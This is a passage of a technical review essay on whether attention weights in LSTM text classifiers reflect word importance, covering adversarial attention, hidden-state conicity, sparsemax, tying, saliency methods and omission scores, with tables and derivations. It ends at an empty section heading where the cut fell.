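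However, part of this correlation arises because the network computes its output from the context vector. A state with a weight of 0.9 makes up most of that vector, so it is bound to contain a lot of information about the output. A state with a weight of 0.001 can contain such information only if it shares it with more heavily weighted states. This would also explain why the correlation is stronger when the weights are more unequal. Mutual information with the correct label, instead of the network's own output, would be a more independent measure.

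Three further tests used the BiLSTM with additive attention. In the first, the researchers fixed the attention weights and trained the encoder and output layer from scratch, to see whether the encoder would move information to the heavily weighted positions. In the second, they fixed the hidden states and trained a new attention layer. In the third, they trained an adversarial network to give the same answers as the original with attention weights as different as possible. The table shows how far the coefficient fell in each test, with a minus sign for a rise:

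| Dataset | Fixed attention | Fixed hidden states | Adversarial attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| News articles | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 1.32 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1.23 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

The coefficient was close to 1 before these changes, so a fall of 1.32 makes it negative. A new attention layer on fixed states did at least as well as the original. Wen and colleagues conclude that the attention layer learns to find informative states, and that the encoder does not place information wherever the weights are large. The evidence about the encoder is weaker because they describe the fixed weights as a constant, and if this means every word had the same weight, the encoder had no heavily weighted position to move information to.

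Wen and colleagues take the adversarial result as a sign that attention is robust, but I think it does more to undermine attention as a guide to words. On the news articles, the divergence between the original and adversarial attention weights was 0.66 out of a maximum of 0.69, so the two networks attended to almost entirely different words. Both were right 96 percent of the time, and in both the most attended states were the most informative. The correlation between attention and informativeness can therefore be high for two attention patterns that differ on nearly every word. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they link the output to the hidden states and not to the input words.

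Their coefficients also describe averages over a dataset, which can hide a lot of variation between texts. Suppose that 100 texts have two words each. The more attended state reveals the answer in 80 texts and the less attended one in 60. The order of the averages matches the order of the weights, so the coefficient is 1. Yet in as many as 20 texts, only the less attended state reveals the answer. A reader therefore can't tell from a coefficient of 0.92 whether the highlighted word in a particular review was the informative one.

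### Why training leads attention to informative states

A classifier's training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly reward attention to informative words. To see why attention still tends to reach them, take a classifier with two classes and a linear output layer:

```
score for the text         s = Σ_j α_j s_j          s_j = w · h_j
change in attention score  Δe_j ∝ (1 − p) α_j y (s_j − s)
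```

The vector w contains the output layer's weights, so s_j is the score the text would get if all the attention went to word j. The correct answer y is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and p is the network's probability for that answer. The second line is the direction gradient descent moves the attention score e_j. A word gains attention if its state supports the correct answer more strongly than the weighted average of all the states does.

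Suppose that in the positive review "a superb film", s_j is 3 for "superb" and 0 for the other two words, and all three start with equal weights. Then s is 1 and p is 0.73. The expression is 0.18 for "superb" and −0.09 for each of the others, so attention shifts towards "superb". The changes shrink as p approaches 1.

In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) analysed these updates for whole vocabularies. They classed words as positive, negative or neutral by how often each occurred in texts of either class. They predicted that positive and negative words would end up with higher attention scores than neutral ones if λ, a factor that divides every score before the softmax, was neither too small nor too large. In their experiments with λ = 10, this generally held for both film reviews and newsgroup posts.

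With λ = 100, positive words in film review sentences had lower attention scores than neutral words, and accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 81.2 percent. Dividing the attention scores by a large λ makes the attention weights nearly equal, so the network averages its word vectors and relies on each word's s_j to get the answer. The choice of λ can therefore reverse which words appear to get attention while barely affecting accuracy.

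Sun and Lu also found a neutral word with an unusually large attention weight. In the three-word text "is this progress", every word had a negative attention score, but "progress" had the least negative one, so it got most of the weight. A large weight may only mean that the other words in the text scored even lower, which is a good reason to save the scores as well as the weights.

Their derivation assumes that word embeddings go straight into the attention layer. In an LSTM, each state also depends on the surrounding words, which makes the updates harder to follow. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied LSTMs directly in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* and proposed that training has two stages. At first, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the network learns to match input words with the outputs they often occur with. Attention then moves to the states that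 already predict the correct output.

To test this, they trained networks whose attention weights stayed equal throughout, and calculated how strongly each hidden state on its own would predict the correct output. They then trained ordinary networks and checked whether the most attended word was among the top 5 percent by this measure. They also calculated Kendall's τ over all the words:

| Task | Most attended word in the top 5% (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Kendall's τ |
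|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews | 53 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 65 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Film review sentences | 20 | 8 | 0.12 |
| News articles | 39 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Translation of image captions | 31 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Translation of talks | 36 | 7 | 0.09 |

A network that never learned attention is therefore fairly good for predicting which word an ordinary network will attend to most, but poor for predicting how it will rank the others. The percentages slightly overstate the agreement because the researchers used the highest value reached at any point in training.

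The reverse experiment supports the proposed order. Snell and colleagues froze a classifier at its random starting values and trained only the attention layer. For whole film reviews, agreement with ordinary attention was 9 percent, against 53 percent for the network with equal weights. Wen and colleagues' new attention layers did well on frozen states, probably because those states came from a trained encoder and were already informative.

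The account also predicts that training can fail if the first stage learns nothing. Snell and colleagues trained translation-style networks to copy a sequence of 40 symbols. When every sequence contained the same 40 symbols in a different order, each input symbol occurred with every output symbol equally often, so the first stage had nothing to learn from. *Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* (2020), apparently an earlier version of the work, reports that 9 of 20 networks failed to learn this task, while all 20 succeeded when the set of symbols varied between sequences.

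A hidden state may carry information from another word. Snell and colleagues showed this with sequences of 40 numbers, labeled positive if they contained a 1. Early in training with equal attention weights, the state at the 1 best predicted the label, but after long training the final state did, wherever the 1 had been. An attention layer that gave the most weight to the most informative state at that stage would favor the end of the sequence, although the 1 alone determined the label.

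This work also suggests why a state's size might correlate with attention. Training pushes the states of words associated with one class further along the output layer's direction w, either positively or negatively. All else being equal, this increases the norm and variance of those states, while the same words gain attention. The correlation between norm and attention should then grow during training and be strongest for these words. None of these studies measured norms or variances, so this remains a prediction.

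### Nouns, verbs and the spread of attention

In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) trained German-to-English LSTM translation models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. For each English word, they calculated the entropy of the attention weights over the German sentence, then averaged the results by the English word's part of speech. Nouns had one of the lowest averages, so attention was usually concentrated on a few German words when the model produced a noun. Attention was more spread out for verbs.

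To find out where the attention went, they used 508 sentences in which people had marked the German words that correspond to each English word. The table gives the share of attention that went to those words:

| English word | Attention to corresponding German words (%) |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 73 |
| Noun | 68 |
| Adjective | 66 |
| Verb | 49 |
| Determiner | 45 |
| Particle, such as "off" | 36 |
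| All words | 54 |

Nouns averaged 1.1 German counterparts and verbs 1.2, so the number of counterparts doesn't explain the difference between them. When the translator produced a verb, some attention went to words other than its German counterparts. Adverbs and negation received 16 percent of that attention, punctuation 14 percent, and auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects 9 percent each. Several of these help determine a verb's form. For instance, German often puts an auxiliary far from its main verb, and a translator needs both to choose the English tense.

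The attention to punctuation is harder to interpret. The encoder read from left to right, so its state at the final full stop was computed from the entire sentence. The decoder may have used that state as a summary of the sentence, though Ghader and Monz didn't test this. If it did, the attention weight on the full stop reflects the words before it.

Attention for verbs differed from the human alignments almost twice as much as attention for nouns, yet the translation model predicted verbs better. The correlation between attention error and prediction error was also lower for verbs. Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs information from beyond the corresponding word to translate a verb. That is plausible, but nouns may be harder to predict simply because English has many more of them. A direct test would be to force the attention onto the corresponding words and check whether verb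 translations get worse.

The part-of-speech tags in this study belong to the English words that the translator produced, but the attention weights belong to the German words that it read. The results are therefore not evidence that nouns receive more attention than verbs. They also don't show whether the hidden states of nouns have high or low entropy, because the entropy reported is that of the attention weights. Testing either claim would require tagging the German words, averaging the attention each received, and computing a statistic of each word's encoder state.

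Ghader and Monz also compared two attention designs, only one of which fed the result of each attention step back into the decoder for the next step. The design with feedback matched the human alignments more closely, with an average loss of 0.25 compared with 0.46 for the other, and translated better. The relationship between attention and word class may therefore depend on the design.

### Similar hidden states and interchangeable weights

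All these accounts assume that it matters which hidden states get the attention, but it hardly matters if the states of a text are nearly identical. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* measured conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean state of its text, for LSTMs trained on 14 tasks. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while for random vectors the range was 0.02 to 0.30.

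To see the effect on the context vector, write each state as the average state m plus a difference d_j:

```
h_j = m + d_j        Σ_j α_j h_j = m + Σ_j α_j d_j
```

Because the attention weights sum to 1, the context vector equals the mean hidden state m plus a weighted sum of each state's deviation from m. Changing the weights changes only the second term. For hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a context vector of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08). For states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the context vector from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

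High conicity doesn't guarantee that the attention weights are interchangeable, because the output layer may amplify small differences between hidden states. If the layer uses only the second coordinate and multiplies it by 10, the swap in the first example changes the score from 0.8 to −0.8 and reverses the answer, even though the conicity is 0.995. The effect on the output has to be tested separately. When the researchers randomly rearranged the attention weights within each text, the LSTM's output changed little on several datasets, so in those cases the differences between states had little effect on the output.

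*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* also reports how well attention agrees with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word's vector would affect the output. Across the 14 tasks, this agreement correlates positively with conicity, at about 0.54. If high conicity were the main reason attention is unreliable, the correlation should be negative. The tasks differ in text length and much else, so this doesn't refute the geometric argument, but it does mean that a network's conicity is a poor guide to how far its attention can be trusted.

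Adding attention may bring hidden states closer together. In *How does Attention Affect the Model?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on film reviews and news articles, with and without attention. They reduced the hidden states to two dimensions, then divided the area of the smallest convex shape containing all of a text's states by the number of words in the text. This area per word was smaller with attention in all three kinds of network.

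Zhang and colleagues interpret the smaller area as a more precise representation of meaning, while the work on conicity treats similar states as a problem. The area supports neither interpretation, because t-SNE, which Zhang and colleagues used to reduce the dimensions, tries to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances or areas. The states may not have moved closer together in the original space. Their attention layer also computed a separate set of weights for every word and averaged the results, while most of the classifiers described here use a single set of weights. A simple and more reliable check would be to compute the variance of the original states around their mean, with and without attention.

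Changing conicity on purpose is a better way to find out what it does. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* tried two methods. One added conicity to the training loss, multiplied by a constant, so that the network had to keep its states diverse as well as answer correctly. The other changed the LSTM itself, removing from each new hidden state the part that lay along the sum of the earlier ones. This is the same projection that amnesic probing uses to remove a direction. The results for the first method were:

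| Task | Conicity of random vectors | Conicity, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after | Correlation of attention with gradients, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 0.25 | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 → 80.0 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.08 | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Pairs of Quora questions | 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.04 | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
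| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.27 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

Conicity fell by at least 70 percent on every task, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Attention agreed better with gradients on 13 of the 14 tasks; the exception was judging whether one sentence implies another. Rearranging the attention weights now changed the output substantially. The researchers also erased hidden states one by one, starting with those that had the highest attention weights, until the classifier's answer changed. With ordinary LSTMs, this often took the removal of a large share of the states, but with the diverse-state networks it happened much sooner.

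On several tasks, the penalty pushed conicity below that of random vectors. On Yelp reviews, it fell to 0.06, compared with 0.14 for random vectors. Hidden states with conicity this low partly cancel each other out when averaged, which is unlikely to happen in an ordinary network. A correlation between norm and attention measured in networks trained with the penalty might therefore not apply to standard LSTMs.

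Diversity training also changed which words got attention. Punctuation's share of attention fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent on Yelp reviews, from 34.0 to 13.8 percent on Amazon reviews, and from 23.0 to 3.4 percent on Quora questions. Adjectives got 49 percent more attention on average across the four review datasets, and nouns got more in other kinds of text classification. The researchers suggest that states in an ordinary LSTM summarise the whole context instead of their own word, which would explain why a state at a full stop can attract so much attention. Probing the states for the identity of the current word, before and after diversity training, would test this.

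Punctuation can account for much of a correlation between variance and attention, so two LSTMs could give very different correlations even with nearly the same accuracy on the same reviews. The difference would depend on whether training penalised similar hidden states.

To check whether attention had moved to useful words, the researchers trained a separate network to select a small set of words sufficient for an accurate prediction. On film review sentences, the selected words made up 24 percent of the text and received 35 percent of the attention in the ordinary LSTM. In the LSTM with diverse states, they made up 18 percent of the text and received 62 percent of the attention. The gain was less clear on Amazon reviews, where attention to the selected words rose from 35 to 40 percent, but their share of the text also rose, from 16 to 24 percent.

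Human judges preferred the new attention maps as explanations in 72 percent of the Yelp reviews and 88 percent of the Quora pairs. The judges saw only the text, the prediction and the two maps, so they could tell whether the highlighted words made sense but not whether the network had relied on them.

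## Whether attention weights measure importance

A hidden-state statistic that tracks attention tracks importance only if attention weights measure importance. Even then, correlations don't pass reliably along a chain. If a statistic has a Pearson correlation of a with the attention weights, and the weights have a correlation of b with importance, the correlation c between the statistic and importance can lie anywhere in this range:

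```
ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))  ≤  c  ≤  ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))
```

When a and b are both positive, c is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If a and b are equal, each has to be above about 0.71. If both are 0.6, for example, c could be anything from −0.28 to 1. For recurrent networks, b is usually well below 0.71.

### Attention against gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of trained BiLSTMs with the two measures of word importance described earlier, deletion scores and gradients. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients leave out a word's influence on the weights themselves. The table gives the average Kendall correlation per text, with a range where the classes differ:

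| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, no recurrence | Deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| News articles | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

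The network without recurrence passes each word's embedding through one small layer, so each state depends on a single word. The algebra shows why its correlations are so much higher. With a linear output layer w and fixed attention weights, the gradient of the score s for word t is

```
no recurrence    ∂s/∂x_t = α_t · wᵀ(∂h_t/∂x_t)
BiLSTM           ∂s/∂x_t = Σ_j α_j · wᵀ(∂h_j/∂x_t)
```

Without recurrence, a word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so weights and gradients agree partly by construction. In a BiLSTM, each word affects every hidden state, so its gradient combines the attention weights of all of them, and a word with a tiny weight can have a large gradient.

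On average, the correlation between gradients and deletion scores was about 0.25 higher than the one between gradients and attention. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or deletion scores as the true measure of importance, and they accept that how high the correlation must be for attention to count as reliable is a matter of judgement. But a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 31 percent of word pairs differently, which is a lot if someone wants to use a heatmap to judge which words matter.

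### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly, without changing the hidden states. When they shuffled the weights within a text, the output often barely changed, even in texts where one word had most of the attention. They then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals without changing the output probability by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. They found adversarial weights with a high divergence for many texts in every dataset.

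In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was". The network gave the review a 1 percent chance of being positive with either set of weights. A reader who saw only the adversarial weights would conclude that the prediction depended mainly on "was".

Diabetes was an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot for patients the network had classed as diabetic, and adversarial weights were hard to find, probably because a few words can indicate diabetes. Attention may therefore be a better guide to importance in tasks like this than in film reviews, where evidence is spread over the text.

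### A reply and four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to the adversarial experiment on two grounds. First, the network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights chosen by hand for each text don't belong to any trained model. Second, an explanation can be true even if another one exists. A two-class classifier reduces all the states of a film review to a single number, and many different sets of weights will therefore give the same result.

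However, they found the correlation experiments convincing. That concession matters more than the dispute about adversaries for anyone using attention to validate a hidden-state statistic.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether attention is needed at all. It compares LSTMs that give every word equal attention weight with LSTMs that learn the weights. On news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On hockey and baseball posts, it was 0.934 and 0.942. The paper drops both datasets from its later tests because weights that contribute almost nothing to performance can't explain much. The same reasoning applies to correlations between attention weights and hidden-state statistics, so it is worth training a network with equal weights before computing them.

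Next, they measured how much the weights change without an adversary, by training eight networks that differed only in their random seeds. The weights for film review sentences were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the adversarial weights for that class looked less remarkable.

A third test used attention weights as a guide for a simpler network, which processes each word separately and so has no access to its neighbours. The researchers forced this network to average its word vectors with weights from elsewhere. For the fourth, they trained a complete LSTM as an adversary, with one set of parameters for all texts and this loss:

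```
loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)
```

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' output probabilities, and KL measures how far the adversary's weights α_a are from the original's α_b. A larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. The F1 scores from these tests were:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Whole film reviews |
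|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

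On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the gain was only about a point on film review sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights capture some importance that doesn't depend on the model. The result is good evidence that the LSTM attends to useful words, but weaker evidence that it relied on them. After processing "not good", for example, an LSTM can lower the weight of "good". The simple network benefits from that use of context, but its improvement doesn't show how the LSTM reached its own answer.

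The adversaries matched the original predictions closely, with weights less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. From this and the adversaries' poor results as guides, Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that nobody can easily "hack" attention. Their full results give this conclusion less support. On whole film reviews, one adversary attended to almost entirely different words from the original, with a divergence of 0.691 (almost the maximum), and still scored 0.888, compared with 0.902 for the original.

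Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the adversarial test can show much about whether attention weights measure importance. An adversary trained to copy another network's outputs also copies its mistakes, which restricts the solutions it can find. Without knowing which words justify the answer, a researcher also can't tell a misleading set of weights from a second good explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to the original question depends on what people want from an explanation. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a human reader, while a *faithful* one identifies what drove the output. Several plausible explanations can coexist, so adversarial weights don't rule out attention as a plausible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree, however, that these weights are a reason for caution about treating attention as faithful. Importance, in the sense used here, is a question of faithfulness.

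### Removing hidden states from the attention layer

Attention might still rank the hidden states correctly, whatever it implies about words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this lower standard. They set the weight of one state to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran only the output layer. Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten classes. In the networks in the table below, recurrent encoders built a vector for each sentence, and the last attention layer weighted the sentences. The table shows how often removing the most attended sentence, or a random other one, changed the answer, in percent of texts:

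| Dataset | Only the most attended | Only the random one | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb film reviews | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But it left the answer unchanged in over 85 percent of texts, although most texts had only a few sentences. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random sentence's weight by 0.4, removing either sentence often had nearly the same small effect on the output probabilities.

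A short calculation shows how this can happen. As before, let s_k be the score that the text would get if all the attention went to state k, so that the actual score s is the weighted average of these. Removing state k and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

```
s' − s = α_k (s − s_k) / (1 − α_k)
```

The effect of removing a state depends on its weight and on how far its own score is from the weighted average. For example, three states with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 1, 3 and −5 give the text a score of 1. Removing the state with 60 percent of the attention changes nothing, because its score is also 1. Removing the one with 10 percent raises the text's score to 1.67. With more than two classes, the formula holds for each class's score separately.

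Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the network's decision changed. The better a ranking reflects importance, the fewer removals this should take. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. Ranking by attention weight took fewer removals than random order, but often many more than ranking by the gradient. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, texts where the gradient took fewer removals outnumbered texts where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

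The comparison somewhat favours the gradient. For a linear score, the gradient with respect to α_k is simply s_k, so ranking by gradient puts the states that most support the current answer first. Attention weights have no sign, so a state with a large weight may support a different class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might identify states that push towards any answer, which their test would miss.

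The type of encoder made a large difference. In networks with attention over individual words, the recurrent versions often produced the same output until a very large share of the states had been removed. The output of convolutional versions, in which a state depends on at most two neighbours on each side, changed much sooner. Versions with no encoder changed sooner still, and in those versions attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder copies the evidence from a few informative words into many states.

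### A weight on a state is not a weight on its word

If a BiLSTM spreads "superb" over a whole review, attention to the state at "film" may really be attention to "superb". Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured the gap by correlating attention with the importance of words and, separately, with the importance of hidden states. They also replaced the softmax with *sparsemax*, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Their average Kendall correlations for BiLSTMs were:

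| Task and attention | Words: gradient | Words: deletion | States: gradient | States: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews, softmax | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Whole film reviews, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Film review sentences, softmax | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Film review sentences, sparsemax | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Hockey and baseball posts, softmax | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
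| Hockey and baseball posts, sparsemax | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Attention weights correlate far more strongly with the importance of hidden states than with that of words, but some of the agreement for hidden states holds by construction. If the weights are fixed and the output layer is linear, the gradient for h_j is α_j w, so ordering the states by gradient length gives the same ranking as ordering them by attention. With sparsemax, a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the context vector, so most of the near-perfect agreement comes from states that could hardly have affected the output. The correlations for words are the informative ones, and they are about as low as those Jain and Wallace found.

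The high correlations for states are consistent with Serrano and Smith's findings, because a ranking can agree with deletion scores on most pairs of states and still be a slow way to find the few whose deletion would change the answer.

To see how thoroughly a BiLSTM mixes its input words, Meister and colleagues calculated how strongly each word influences the length of a given hidden state. They took the entropy of these influences, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means every word has the same influence. This entropy averaged 0.93 for film review sentences and 0.71 for whole reviews. If some words had equal influence and the rest had none, a score of 0.93 would correspond to about 15 words in a 19-word sentence, and 0.71 to about 40 words in a 179-word review.

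Like an attention weight, a hidden-state statistic at position t may not describe word t. The variance of h_t, for example, may be high because of a word several positions earlier.

Sparse attention doesn't solve the problem, because even a few hidden states can carry information from many words. When Meister and colleagues varied the degree of sparsity, importance stayed spread over many words at every setting. They write that it spread further as attention became sparser, but their correlations between the sparsity setting and this spread indicate the opposite. The correlation for whole film reviews, for example, is −0.935, and a higher setting in their formula means sparser attention. Sparser attention also agreed less well with word importance on whole film reviews, but their table shows no consistent pattern on the other two tasks.

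### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, blame the training task. A classifier gets no reward for keeping a record of each word, so its hidden states can drift away from the words they stand for. They tried several remedies. *Tying* adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and the embedding e_t of its word:

```
penalty = (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²
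```

The constant δ sets its strength. Another remedy hides 15 percent of the words and trains the network to guess them from its hidden states, alongside the classification task. With additive attention, the results were:

| | Ordinary BiLSTM | Tying | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film review sentences** | | | |
| F1 (%) | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Points lost when weights are shuffled | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
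| Mutual information, word and state | 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Average probability from one state | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| **Whole film reviews** | | | |
| F1 (%) | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Points lost when weights are shuffled | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Mutual information, word and state | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Average probability from one state | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The mutual information, estimated from clusters of embeddings and clusters of states for frequent words, rose sharply, so the states kept more information about their own words. The last row for each task gives the probability of the network's answer when all the attention goes to a single state, averaged over the states. In ordinary networks, most states in a confidently classified sentence gave nearly the same answer as the whole text. Shuffling the weights therefore has little effect, because when every s_k is close to s, the formula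 above gives an effect close to zero for every state. With tying, the states of neutral words moved towards a probability of 0.5, and only a few states could support a confident answer.

Accuracy fell by about a point. The work on diverse hidden states in the previous section changed the states for a similar reason and also made outputs more sensitive to the weights.

Greater sensitivity to attention weights is necessary for the weights to be faithful, but it doesn't prove that they are. Tutek and Šnajder had no annotations of which words justified each answer, and they don't claim that the remedies are sufficient. Early trials with deeper networks also suggest that the problem grows with depth. In an ordinary three-layer LSTM, shuffling the attention weights lowered performance by only 0.7 points on film review sentences and 1.4 on whole reviews.

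Tying would also change what a hidden-state statistic measures. If h_t stays close to the word's embedding, its variance and norm will be close to the embedding's, which are the same in every sentence. Any correlation with attention would then largely reflect which words the text contains.

### Measuring word importance directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention to find important words when *saliency methods* exist for that purpose. An attention weight reflects one point in the computation, after the encoder has combined information from different words. Saliency methods cover the whole computation from a word's embedding to the output. Researchers also judge attention by comparing it with gradients, which suggests using the gradients directly. Most saliency methods need only one forward pass through the network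 and one or more backward passes.

Write f for the network's score for a class, x_i for the embedding of word i, and b for a neutral input such as all zeros:

```
gradient               ‖∂f/∂x_i‖
gradient × input       (∂f/∂x_i) · x_i
integrated gradients   (average of ∂f/∂x_i on the way from b to x) · (x_i − b_i)
occlusion              f(x) − f(x with x_i set to zero)
```

The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed. The other three estimate how much the input contributed to the output. If f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₁ contributes only 0.3 and x₂ contributes 2.

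Integrated gradients can measure an input's contribution even where the function has levelled off. For f = tanh(x) at x = 3, the gradient is about 0.01, so gradient times input gives 0.03, although the input raised the output from 0 to 0.995. Multiplying the input by the average gradient between 0 and 3 gives the full 0.995. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. It needs special rules for LSTM layers.

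Bastings and Filippova don't recommend a particular method, and they list several weaknesses. Removing a word produces a text unlike those in training, so the output may change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods give unintuitive results. One number per word also can't describe how words interact. For example, if a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting only one of them may not change the output, even though the output depends on at least one being present.

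They also question the focus on classifying single texts. A translation model gets much worse with equal attention weights, while many text classifiers hardly change, so attention may be more informative where the network depends on it. Even in translation, saliency methods match words with their translations better than attention does, according to work they cite.

A study of hidden-state statistics should therefore correlate them with a saliency score as well as with attention. Deletion is a good choice of score because its formula doesn't contain the hidden state. Multiplying h_t by its gradient would put the state's size on both sides of the correlation.

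### Omission scores by part of speech

A direct measure also works for networks without attention. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the *omission score*, which compares the final hidden state for a sentence S with the final state after leaving out word i:

```
omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))
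```

The researchers applied the method to GRU networks trained on image captions. One network predicted a vector describing the image, another predicted the next word, and the two shared word embeddings. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the image-predicting network's scores were highest for "baby" and "bed". When the researchers left out "baby" and used the network to search for a matching picture, it retrieved one of a grown man lying on a bed.

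In the captions of 5,000 images, omission scores in the image-predicting network were high for nouns, lower for adjectives, lower still for verbs, and close to zero for most function words. The word-predicting network's scores were much more even, and it was more sensitive than the image-predicting network to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. Which parts of speech matter therefore depends on the task, even with the same captions and embeddings. A finding that nouns have unusual hidden states wouldn't establish that they are important unless it also specified the network's task.

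The same word could also have very different scores. "Dog" and "laptop" had high scores as the subject of a sentence but low ones when joined to an earlier noun by "and". Kádár and colleagues used regressions to see how much of the variation different properties explain:

| Network | Word alone | Word and position | Word and grammatical role | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-predicting | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
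| Word-predicting | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Separate language model | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

These are shares of the variance in omission scores, measured on captions the regressions hadn't seen. Position matters most in the networks that predict words, where later words have higher scores. This may be due more to the measure than to the networks. A language model makes a prediction after every word, but the omission score uses only the state at the end of the sentence. An early determiner may have been essential for predicting the noun after it and have left no trace in the final state. For these networks, the change in the probabilities of the following words would be a better measure of importance.

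The omission score suits the image-predicting network better, because that network computes its answer from the final state with a single matrix. The score still measures change in the state rather than in the output, and the cosine ignores changes in the state's length. Kádár and colleagues proposed comparing omission scores with attention weights in networks that have both. Jain and Wallace later made a similar comparison using deletion.

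### Weight times length, and attention sinks

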